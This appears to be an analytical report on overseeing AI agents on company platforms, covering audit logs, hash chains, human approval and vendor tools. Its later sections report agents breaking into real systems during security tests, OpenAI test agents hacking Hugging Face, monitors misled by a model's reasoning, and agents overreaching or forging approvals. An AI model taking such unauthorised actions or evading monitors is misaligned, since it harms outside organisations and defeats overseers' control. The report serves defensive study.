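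Some evidence suggests that errors overlap this much or more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The comparison used an old OpenAI model, and forecasting differs from most company work. All three models may also have lacked the same information about the future.

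*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model prone to writing a certain security flaw is also prone to miss it when reviewing the code and to omit tests for it. A team with one coding agent faces this risk too, but on a shared platform the same flaw could go undetected in every team's code.

Using a different company's model as the checker may help less than it appears to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how differently models behave. A platform team could measure the overlap by giving both models tasks with known answers and counting the errors they share. A check that doesn't use a model, such as a test suite or a comparison with the original record, is safer where possible.

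Tool descriptions are another shared component, and small errors in them can do surprising damage. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the tools of an agent running Hunyuan-3-High and measured the effect. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered the agent's success rate by only about five percentage points. Making a tool's description false did the most harm of any change, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between types of change. An agent can notice that a tool is missing and look for another way, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error message. A wrong description in a shared registry would probably be harder to notice than an outage, and every agent that loads it would receive the same wrong information.

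### Repairs that reach every team

The main counterargument is that a shared platform can also deliver a fix to every team at once. If a tool description is wrong, the platform team can correct it in the registry, and every agent that loads the tool will get the new text. Separate deployments would each need the correction.

These repairs can be less reliable with agents than with ordinary software. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes an agent that learns to schedule events by listing people under "attendees". The service then renames the field to "guests". The agent receives the new definition but uses the old name from memory, and the service accepts the request and creates an event with nobody invited. Across several models, experienced agents failed most tasks after such a change, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. A platform that updates a tool should also clear agents' old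 notes about it, and the tool should reject outdated field names instead of ignoring them.

A repair can also disrupt tasks that are already running. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), all 17 coding systems tested, including some running Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored zero on tasks in which a tool, permission or session changed after work had begun. To succeed, an agent had to switch to the new interface without disturbing anything unrelated. Except in an emergency, a platform should let running tasks finish on the old version and start new ones on the repaired version.

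Duplicate filters can also block corrections to shared facts. MemClaw rejects new notes that closely resemble existing ones, but a correction is often almost identical to the mistake. For example, "the service runs in Dublin" differs from "the service runs in Frankfurt" by one word. In a test of 400 conflicting notes, the filter rejected 206, partly because the researchers' invented notes were so alike. Whenever both notes in a pair got through, MemClaw correctly marked the older one as outdated.

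Repairs work best when agents don't have to change anything they do. MemClaw's fix for fetching items by ID changed the server's check but left the request as it was, so it closed the gap for every fleet without any team having to update its agents. After the fix, the service refused all 36 attempts to read another fleet's items by agents without the right to do so. It still allowed all 36 attempts by agents with that right, and all 12 by agents reading within their own fleet.

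## Whether audit records show who did what and why

When one agent's mistake affects several teams, an investigator has to trace it to its source before anyone can be sure the repair is complete. Mathew and colleagues give an example of a record that doesn't go back far enough, based on a pattern they saw in several uses of agents at Uber. An on-call engineer asks the Oncall Agent to handle an alert. The Investigation Agent finds that the system is healthy and the alert is misconfigured, so it passes the job to the Monitoring Agent, which opens a pull request to change the alert's threshold. The pull request names only the Monitoring Agent, not the engineer or the other two agents.

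Suppose the new threshold is too high, and a week later a real outage doesn't set off an alarm. The engineer may have asked for the wrong thing, the Investigation Agent may have misread the data, or the Monitoring Agent may have picked a bad number. Each mistake needs a different fix, but an investigator can't tell from the pull request which one happened.

### What an investigator needs

This table compares the pull request with a complete record of the same work, using some invented details.

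| What the investigator needs | In the pull request | In a complete record |
|---|---|---|
| **Person who began the task** | Missing | The on-call engineer, as identified by the login system |
| **Request** | Missing | The engineer's original message about the alert |
| **Agents and versions** | "Monitoring Agent" | All three agents in order, each with its model, instructions and tools at the time |
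| **Inputs** | Missing | The alert's settings, and the logs and metrics that the Investigation Agent read |
| **Tool calls** | One edited file | Every call with its time and values, including calls that failed |
| **Permission decisions** | Missing | The decision on each call and the rule behind it |
| **Results** | The new threshold | What each tool returned, what the agents told one another, and who approved the change |

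An agent's name doesn't show which version of it acted, because its team may have changed the instructions or switched models since the incident. Surapani and colleagues suggest computing a fingerprint of an agent's instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels its credentials. Recording the fingerprint in each audit entry would also show whether two actions came from the same version. The company would still have to keep the old versions, since nobody can recover an agent's instructions from a fingerprint.

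Audit records of permission decisions need more detail than "allowed" or "refused". In Tallam's design, a policy engine can also rewrite a request, remove some of the agent's permissions or ask a person. The audit entry lists the rules that led to the decision, and each system that enforces the decision adds whether enforcement succeeded. An investigator can then tell whether an approved call took effect.

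Uber now has a dashboard that shows a session as a sequence of people, agents and tools, with the permission decision at each step. Mathew and colleagues think the pull request should also show what the engineer asked for and some of the agents' earlier decisions.

### Three separate claims

An audit record can support any one of three claims without supporting the others: that the platform recorded the action, that nobody has altered the record since, and that the record explains why the agent acted. People can easily mistake it for proof of all three.

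A gateway's log can be intact and still be missing calls that went around the gateway, such as the web requests that Sierra's coding agents wrote for themselves. An investigator would need records from the network or the receiving systems to find those calls.

Tallam blames some gaps on treating audit records as ordinary logs with a compliance label. Programmers write ordinary logs for debugging, and each programmer decides what to include. An audit record needs a fixed format and an entry for every decision. Readers should also be able to tell a missing entry from a step that never happened, which is possible if each entry has identifiers for the steps before and after it.

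### How a chain of hashes exposes a deletion

A platform can make changes to a log detectable by linking the log's entries with hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and changing the data almost always changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand. A toy version that shows the principle turns each entry into a number, adds seven times the previous hash, and keeps the last three digits.

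| Entry | Content as a number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Engineer asks the Oncall Agent for help** | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| **2. Investigation Agent reports that the alert is wrong** | 268 | 7 × 412 + 268 = 3,152 | 152 |
| **3. Monitoring Agent opens the pull request** | 735 | 7 × 152 + 735 = 1,799 | 799 |

Suppose someone deletes entry 2 to hide the Investigation Agent's mistake. An auditor who recalculates the chain goes straight from entry 1 to entry 3 and gets 7 × 412 + 735 = 3,619, or a hash of 619. The log still contains 799, so the auditor knows something has changed.

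But anyone who controls the whole log can also replace 799 with 619. The two remaining entries then form a valid chain, and an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 already form a valid chain.

The auditor can catch both changes with a copy of the latest hash, 799, held where the log's owner cannot alter it. The rewritten log ends in 619 and the shortened one in 152, so neither matches the copy. On an internal agent platform, the platform team may run both the gateway and the log, so another group, such as internal audit, should hold the copy.

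Tallam also proposes that the policy engine sign each entry. If the signature covers the previous entry's hash, someone who can edit the log but does not have the signing key cannot repair the chain after a deletion. They could still remove entries from the end of the log without breaking the chain.

The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when someone made it. If the platform sends out its latest hash once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed. Hashes also don't detect entries that were false when written, such as an agent's report of a wrong result.

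### Whether the record explains the agent's reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a platform can store that text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) relied on such text to explain why Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models mostly wrote that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded in July that they believed it.

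In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the stored transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

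These reruns are better evidence of what influenced each model than the explanation it wrote. A company can run similar tests only if it stores the full inputs and tool results and can still use the same version of the model. Even then, a rerun shows how the model tends to behave, which may differ from what it did in the original run. For example, Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but continued in most of the reruns.

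Permission decisions are much easier to explain. Tallam's policy engine always makes the same decision given the same request, permissions, rules and session history. An investigator can therefore repeat a disputed decision and find the rule responsible. Repeating the decision explains why the platform allowed the new threshold, but not why the Monitoring Agent chose it.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature proves that someone used a key, but not that a person understood and wanted the result. For example, the on-call engineer's verified name would not show that the engineer wanted a higher threshold.

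### Why separate logs do not add up to one account

A task that passes through several systems leaves part of its history in each one. In a September 2026 comparison of authorisation designs, Surapani and colleagues sum up the problem as "Audit is per-component, not per-workflow". They rated three designs against seven requirements:

| Requirement | MCP server with a company login system | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Workflow across two companies |
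|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace each call to a verified chain of people and agents** | Partial | Substantial | None |
| **State exactly what authority an agent receives** | Substantial | Partial | None |
| **Never pass on more authority than an agent received** | None | None | None |
| **Limit what an agent can learn by combining permitted calls** | None | None | None |
| **Let authority expire or be revoked as the task changes** | Substantial | Substantial | None |
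| **Check each call outside the model** | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| **Keep tamper-resistant records that lead back to a person** | Partial | Substantial | None |

Bedrock Agents, Amazon's managed service for running agents, keeps better records than the MCP design because Amazon manages the logging. In the third design, the two companies share no login system or log store, so neither can assemble the whole history.

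Surapani and colleagues based their ratings on specifications and platform documentation. They did not test running systems or use incident data, and they devised the workflow across two companies as an illustration. Bedrock's ratings for tracing and records look generous. Its logs can attribute each call to the agent's service role, but Surapani and colleagues note that the logs do not identify the person behind the request.

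Joining the logs afterwards is difficult because systems use different formats and clocks, and an agent may shorten the original request before passing it on. If the Monitoring Agent was handling requests from five engineers when it opened the pull request, the time alone doesn't show whose request led to it. An identifier that stays with the task from start to finish would solve that problem.

Logs also expire at different times. Suppose a company deletes chat messages after 30 days but keeps pull requests for years. An investigator who looks two months later will find the pull request that changed the alert but not the chat message in which the engineer requested it. A team with one agent for one application is more likely to have the whole history in a single log.

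Tallam tested whether partial records could still set limits on what agents might have done. In 1,000 simulated workflows, the reconstruction never left out an action that had taken place, which would help an investigator estimate how much an incident could have affected. But Tallam defines a good reconstruction as one that narrows as more entries become available, and in the tests it never narrowed. The test is therefore weak evidence that additional records would help rule out actions.

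The number of companies with this problem is uncertain. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The other 72% would include an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments, so accountability may be missing in fewer deployments than the roughly three-quarters that Surapani and colleagues suggest.

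Uber's system was not one of the three designs. Its dashboard suggests that a company can link its records of who did what if all its agents use the same identity system. Mathew and colleagues do not report how many sessions have a complete trace.

### Records that nobody read

Even a complete, unaltered record is useful only if someone reads it. Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Within a day, Anthropic had found all three of its incidents, the earliest from April. It acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

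The first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, whose record had been available for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (Stan, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, 10 September 2026). A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them all. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

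*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unauthorised message between OpenAI's test agents to 12 May. One internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

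According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Older activity also kept emerging during the investigation, and on 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had accessed a few outside accounts during other tests.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the affected service in early July, they cleared the agents' messages. OpenAI had other records, since its August timeline quotes an agent's reasoning from 12 May. A company whose only evidence is on the damaged system should copy that evidence before repairing the system.

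These events happened during security tests with reduced safeguards, so they do not show how often agents misbehave on ordinary company platforms. But both companies build AI models and are unusually skilled at reading agents' transcripts. A company with less expertise has even more reason to set automatic alerts instead of relying on someone to search the logs later.

Alerts should depend on what an agent does as well as what it writes. Anthropic tested monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, and these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated. An alert for any connection to an unapproved address does not depend on the agent's explanation. A platform could add similar alerts for calls with no person's name attached or sudden changes in how an agent uses tools.

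### What complete records expose

The inputs and results that help an investigator can also contain passwords, health records, legal advice and customers' addresses. If an agent reads a support ticket, a full log may keep a copy of the whole ticket. Someone who breaks into the log could read data from many teams without breaking into those teams' systems. Surapani and colleagues add that the data may concern people who had no part in the task.

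The platform can remove sensitive details before it writes an audit entry, but this may also remove evidence of what caused an incident. If hostile text in an email led an agent to make a payment, the investigator needs to see that text. Recording only high-risk actions in full could also lose the text, because reading the email would probably count as low-risk.

Deleting personal data from the log can conflict with keeping the log verifiable. One solution is to delete an entry's content and keep its hash. In the toy chain, an auditor who has the hash 152 can still check entry 3 without seeing entry 2, but can no longer check what entry 2 contained. A short item such as a phone number also needs a random value mixed in before hashing, or someone could try every possible number until one matched. The platform would delete that random value along with the data.

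Surapani and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires automatic event records for high-risk systems, which may include some agents used in employment or healthcare. But data protection law limits how much personal data a company should keep, and it does not specify how much of an agent's history is enough for accountability. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a company show that an authorised person approved an action without revealing who it was, but these methods are not ready for long chains of agents.

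Recording employees' requests to agents in full can also expose their unfinished drafts, basic questions, mistakes and how long each job took. If managers use these records to judge performance, employees may turn to personal AI tools that the company does not record. The company could show managers only team totals and allow only investigators with a stated reason to read the full text. It should also record who reads the logs, since a platform administrator may be able to see more of the company's private work than any agent can.

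## Whether people can review the agents' work

An audit record can't restore a deleted database, so companies also have people check what agents do. These checks should preferably happen before any damage occurs, since later checks can prevent less of it.

### When a person can step in

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, review a finished change before it takes effect, or examine a sample of completed work afterwards.

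| Kind of check | Harm it can prevent | Harm it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval before an action** | A harmful action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to an outsider | Damage from earlier steps that needed no approval |
| **Review of a finished change** | Faulty code or settings that take effect only after the review | Data that the agent leaked or altered while it worked |
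| **Sampling afterwards** | Repeats of a mistake, and further damage from one that nobody had noticed | The original mistake |

In the earlier example of the misconfigured alert, a reviewer could have rejected the pull request with the wrong threshold, or someone sampling that week's alert changes might have noticed it before the outage. Neither check would have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the kinds of human control and lists only one that pauses the agent, which is approval during a run.

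Some products ask a person to approve a whole plan. Devin, a commercial coding agent, does this and asks again when it has a pull request ready. Approving a plan can cover dozens of steps at once, but the plan can't include what the agent has yet to discover, such as hostile text in a file it hasn't opened.

Sampling finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If 1% of runs contain a certain error, a reviewer who reads 300 random runs has a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the error occurs in one run in 10,000, the chance is 3%.

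### The hours that review takes

Uber's agents run about 60,000 times a week, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week. Suppose 5% of the runs need one approval each, an approval takes two minutes, and reviewing a pull request takes 15 minutes. The companies' actual rates and times may be quite different.

- **Approvals:** 60,000 × 5% × 2 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours a week
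- **Pull requests:** 1,300 × 15 minutes = 19,500 minutes, or 325 hours a week

A platform with both workloads would need 425 hours of review a week, about as much as 11 full-time employees could do. That averages about five minutes for each of 5,000 engineers, but few of them may be able to judge a particular request. If only 20 people understand the systems involved, the approvals alone take five hours of each person's week. The pull request figure also assumes one reviewer. At Stripe, the engineer who asked for the change inspects it before a colleague does, which could double the time spent reviewing pull requests to 650 hours a week.

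Having people approve every action is impractical at this scale. If each of the 60,000 weekly runs involved 20 actions and each approval took two minutes, reviewing them would take 40,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 1,000 people.

In practice, people decide much faster than that. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the 3,000 approvals would take less than seven hours a week instead of 100. The actions in the experiment were simpler than most production changes, but a company that budgets for careful review could still get hasty decisions.

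### Approval fatigue

After many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Security specialists call this approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier figures.

Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because testers rarely refused the dangerous commands planted in it. The testers also added little to the automatic reviewer. It missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and they caught only six of those 116. A company that has a tired person check commands after an automatic reviewer may therefore gain very little.

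People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, for reasons unrelated to safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

Prompts also fail when people turn them off or can't understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

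Participants in Yan's study approved many actions the user hadn't asked for, even though the prompts were clear and in plain language. The assistant took 18 actions over a simulated day, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who were asked to approve each action allowed those seven 40% of the time. The one they allowed most often was a harmless-looking call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they still allowed about a third, including the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. Participants had no real accounts at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

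A platform should not treat a long run of approvals as a sign of trust and stop asking for them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

### Approvals that an agent could reach

Even an attentive person offers little protection if the agent can answer the approval prompt itself. In 2026, Mouzouni compared the approval features of four enterprise agent platforms: Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. All four could involve a person in a decision, but none delivered approvals through a channel that the agent could neither read nor write to, and none required separate authentication for the approval.

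A hijacked agent that can write to the channel might forge the person's answer or change the description the person sees. Copilot Studio came closest to a separate channel because it can send its request by email, but later steps of the agent can read the reply as text. Reading a reply is less dangerous than writing one, because an agent has to learn somehow whether it may proceed. But reading becomes a serious problem if the reply contains a code the agent could reuse.

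Separate authentication, such as a fingerprint or a code from a phone, is evidence that the right person is making the decision. Without it, anyone at an unlocked laptop could approve a payment, and so could an agent that controls the user's signed-in browser.

Mouzouni surveyed only four platforms and judged them from public documentation, without testing any. The results show that the vendors had not documented these protections, but they don't show that an agent has approved its own request. Mouzouni also proposes a rival design with both protections, though its prototype only simulates the separate channel. The design would reserve the strongest approvals for actions such as signing a contract, and let people confirm an internal message in the agent's own window.

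A company can add these features without waiting for its vendor. Sierra's gateway, for example, already routes requests to mix two customers' data through a separate approval channel.

### Code review at twice the volume

Reviewers of finished code are also short of attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

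The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but it is much weaker evidence that the code is safe.

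A reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Engineers often write a new fix instead, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for months, especially if fewer people are reading the code. The measure also counts a change reversed within a minute the same as one that caused a six-hour outage. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

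The number of failures can also grow while the share of changes that engineers reverse stays the same. At 2%, engineers reverse 20 of 1,000 changes and 60 of 3,000, and each one may have affected customers before they reversed it.

He and colleagues also checked whether bug fixes soon followed AI-written changes. Developers were no more likely to follow such a change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the researchers could not tell from the data which fixes repaired which changes. The company's own agents came into use only near the end of the study, so most of the results concern tools that developers directed themselves.

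Review seems to be least common where people run many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. Agents probably don't account for the whole gap, since the rate for those contributors was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were common.

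In a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI review software, 47% of engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The evidence on shared errors between models suggests that a model can miss its own mistakes, so self-review is a poor substitute for a test suite or an independent reader.

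AI review can still help human reviewers. Anthropic runs an automated reviewer on nearly all its pull requests, and the share with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. A person still decides whether to approve each request. But more comments don't necessarily mean less work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found in a survey that developers who used AI review reported about as much difficulty keeping up as those who did not.

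### The case for more human approval

A new agent has no track record, and nobody yet knows how it will fail. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises advice from an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives. A company should require human approval at first and give an agent more freedom only once it has proved reliable. The company should also be able to take that freedom away.

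Automatic checks also miss things. Anthropic tested an early version of its automatic reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge this better because they know what they meant, provided they read the permission prompt. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

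### The case for fewer, better-chosen approvals

Reviewers have limited attention, so each unnecessary approval prompt makes the important ones less effective. Slow approval also causes problems. The same AWS report describes two-week experiments that wait a month for approval, after which some teams stop asking for it. Stripe lets its coding agents run unattended until they finish a pull request, which its engineers then review.

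*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to people. Meta has used it at a very large scale. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. A statistical model then estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer reads the code. Finally, automated checks validate the change. Certain AI-written changes qualify for automatic merging only if others of the same kind have caused no incidents for 60 days.

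Meta's automatic review system, RADAR, had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the study. People later reversed these changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and the RADAR changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. RADAR picks the safest changes, so they should have done better than the rest even without review. The results show that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but not that automatic review is as good as human review.

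In an example from Adams and colleagues, a risk score might flag 10% of changes, including 60% of those that would cause incidents. If people reviewed only the flagged changes, reviewing the 1,300 weekly pull requests in the workload calculation would take about 33 hours instead of 325. But the other 40% of harmful changes would reach production without a person reading them, unless another check stopped them.

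Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask me" for 81% of them. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, yet these participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show what caused the gap. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the important ones.

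Before deleting anything, Salesforce's WaiiPlanner asks, for example, "Delete transform 'CustomerAggregation'?" and waits for an answer, as Saraf describes. This prompt is well chosen because it names the action and its target, and appears only when the agent is about to change something. Salesforce's search agent only reads data, so it doesn't need one. The prompt would be even more useful if it listed the reports that depend on the transform and showed whether anyone could restore it.

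Automatic limits can reduce the harm from a mistaken approval. If the platform kept deleted items for 30 days, people could restore something they had carelessly approved for deletion. A spending cap or a block on changes to critical services works even when the person approving is tired. With these limits, a company can save human approval for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and dependent on what someone intended. The peer review Amazon added for production access is easier to sustain if it covers few enough changes for people to read them properly.

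The evidence favours this second approach for established agents, with people approving more of an agent's actions during its first weeks. Either way, a company should test whether its approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to decide and how often they refuse. It also recommends planting clearly wrong but harmless proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. If reviewers catch only 5 of 50 planted proposals, the agent is in practice running almost unsupervised.

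## Whether outside agents and tools can be trusted like in-house ones

When an in-house agent fails, the platform team can read its code and instructions, change them and test the result. If a vendor supplied the agent, the model or one of the tools, the team may not be able to do any of this. The team's control depends on which part the vendor supplied and where that part runs.

### Four arrangements

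A company that wants an agent to handle refund requests could build one and rent only the model, buy a finished agent and run it on its own machines, or subscribe to one that runs on the vendor's machines. It could also build an agent that calls a vendor's tool, such as one that checks for fraud.

| Arrangement | Inspect | Restrict | Log | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside model, in-house agent** | The agent's code, instructions and tools, but not how the model works | The data sent to the model, and every tool call | Every prompt, answer and tool call | The agent, or only the model if another can replace it |
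| **Bought agent on the company's machines** | Its settings, files and network connections, but often not its code | Its files, network access and credentials | Calls through the gateway; its internal steps only if the product records them | The program and its credentials |
| **Agent on the vendor's machines** | Its settings and whatever the vendor shows | Its access to company systems, but not its use of data it already has | Calls that reach company systems; the vendor holds the rest | Its access; the agent itself only if the vendor provides a way |
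| **Outside tool, in-house agent** | The tool's description, inputs and results, but not its code | Which agents call it and what they send | Each call and result | The route to the tool, but not the vendor's copies of data |

Many products combine these arrangements. A coding agent bought from a vendor may run on an employee's laptop while its model runs on the vendor's machines. The company can then limit what the agent's commands can do, but it still sends its code to the vendor.

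An agent on the vendor's machines can be the hardest to stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, found four with no documented way to stop a running agent. On some enterprise platforms, a customer could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The customer can still revoke the agent's credentials, which protects the customer's own systems but doesn't stop the agent from working on data the vendor already holds.

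The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry on ServiceNow's product, notes that all ServiceNow installations identify themselves to other systems as "ServiceNow/1.0". When a company system logs a request with this label, the label doesn't show whether an agent or some other ServiceNow function sent it. Giving the agent its own service account would distinguish its requests from the others.

### Why Uber checks outside tools more strictly

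Uber puts outside vendors' MCP servers through stricter checks than its own because vendors have different standards for handling data, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If an internal tool receives a customer's address, Uber's own rules govern who can read it and when to delete it. A vendor may keep the address longer or share it with a subcontractor. Redacting what tools return, as Uber does, doesn't prevent this, so a company also needs to limit what its agents send out.

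Outside tools also call for caution because a company has to wait for the vendor to fix them, whereas it can fix flaws in its own tool server as soon as it finds them. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. Fixes were available for five that the researchers had publicly identified, but many of the others were still unpatched in late November. In controlled experiments, the researchers got past security checks in software from AWS, so buying from a large vendor doesn't remove the risk.

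These findings don't show that outside tools have more flaws than internal ones. Internal servers may use the same software, and most companies don't have outside researchers checking their internal servers for flaws.

### How agents reached Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had reached some of Anthropic's internal systems through outside vendors' business software. It ran the agents under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test the company's security. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems but said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

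Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems facing leading US AI developers, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Washington Post story, which a Chinese news site summarised (凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026)). Cathedral also sells AI security tools, so it had a commercial reason to publicise its claim that it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort.

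Anthropic said Cathedral overstated the national security implications of its findings, did not fully follow the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it accessed as little data as possible. Its report was still a draft, and neither company had publicly named the vendors or the flaws.

The agents belonged to the testers, so the case is weak evidence of how a bought agent would behave. But it is a reason for closer checks on any outside product connected to internal systems, including agents. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access the same day it detected some of the activity, and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed fixes. To respond that way, a company has to know what each outside product can access and be able to work without it for a while.

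### Why in-house agents may need the same checks

Nearly all the products in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An in-house agent that uses one of these models is exposed to the same kinds of hostile text as a bought agent, such as an instruction hidden in an email, and writing the surrounding code in-house does not make the model better at resisting it.

A widely sold product may also get more testing. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 products had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws. AppOmni was able to examine ServiceNow's agents because ServiceNow sells them, and it discovered that they could recruit one another by default. If an internal platform had the same default, the company's own staff would have to find it. An employee who builds an agent by filling in a form may test it on only a few examples.

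But popular products also attract attackers, and a compromised product can harm many customers at once, as happened in the LiteLLM attacks. The index leaves out companies' internal agents, so it can't show whether outside or in-house agents are safer.

The argument for treating outside and in-house agents equally is strongest for limits on actions. If agents may refund up to $100 without approval, the limit should apply whether the company bought the agent or built it, because the same mistake costs the same amount. The argument is weaker for inspection and repair, because a company has more control over its own software. A sensible policy would set the same limits on actions for every agent, then add checks wherever the company can't see what happens to its data or fix a fault itself.

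### What vendors disclose

The index covers products available on 31 December 2025, including 13 made to automate business tasks. Researchers searched public documents and websites for information about each product, including information on eight safety topics, but did not test the products.

| What the researchers found | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| **Documented sandboxing or a separate virtual machine** | 9 |
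| **No published results from the vendor's own safety tests** | 25 |
| **No information about testing by a third party** | 23 |
| **Documented third-party testing** | 3 |
| **Known incidents or reported security concerns** | 8 |

Business products had no published information on 66% of safety topics, compared with 44% for chat products. For seven of the 13 business products, the published information described protections that customers could set up, but no sandboxing.

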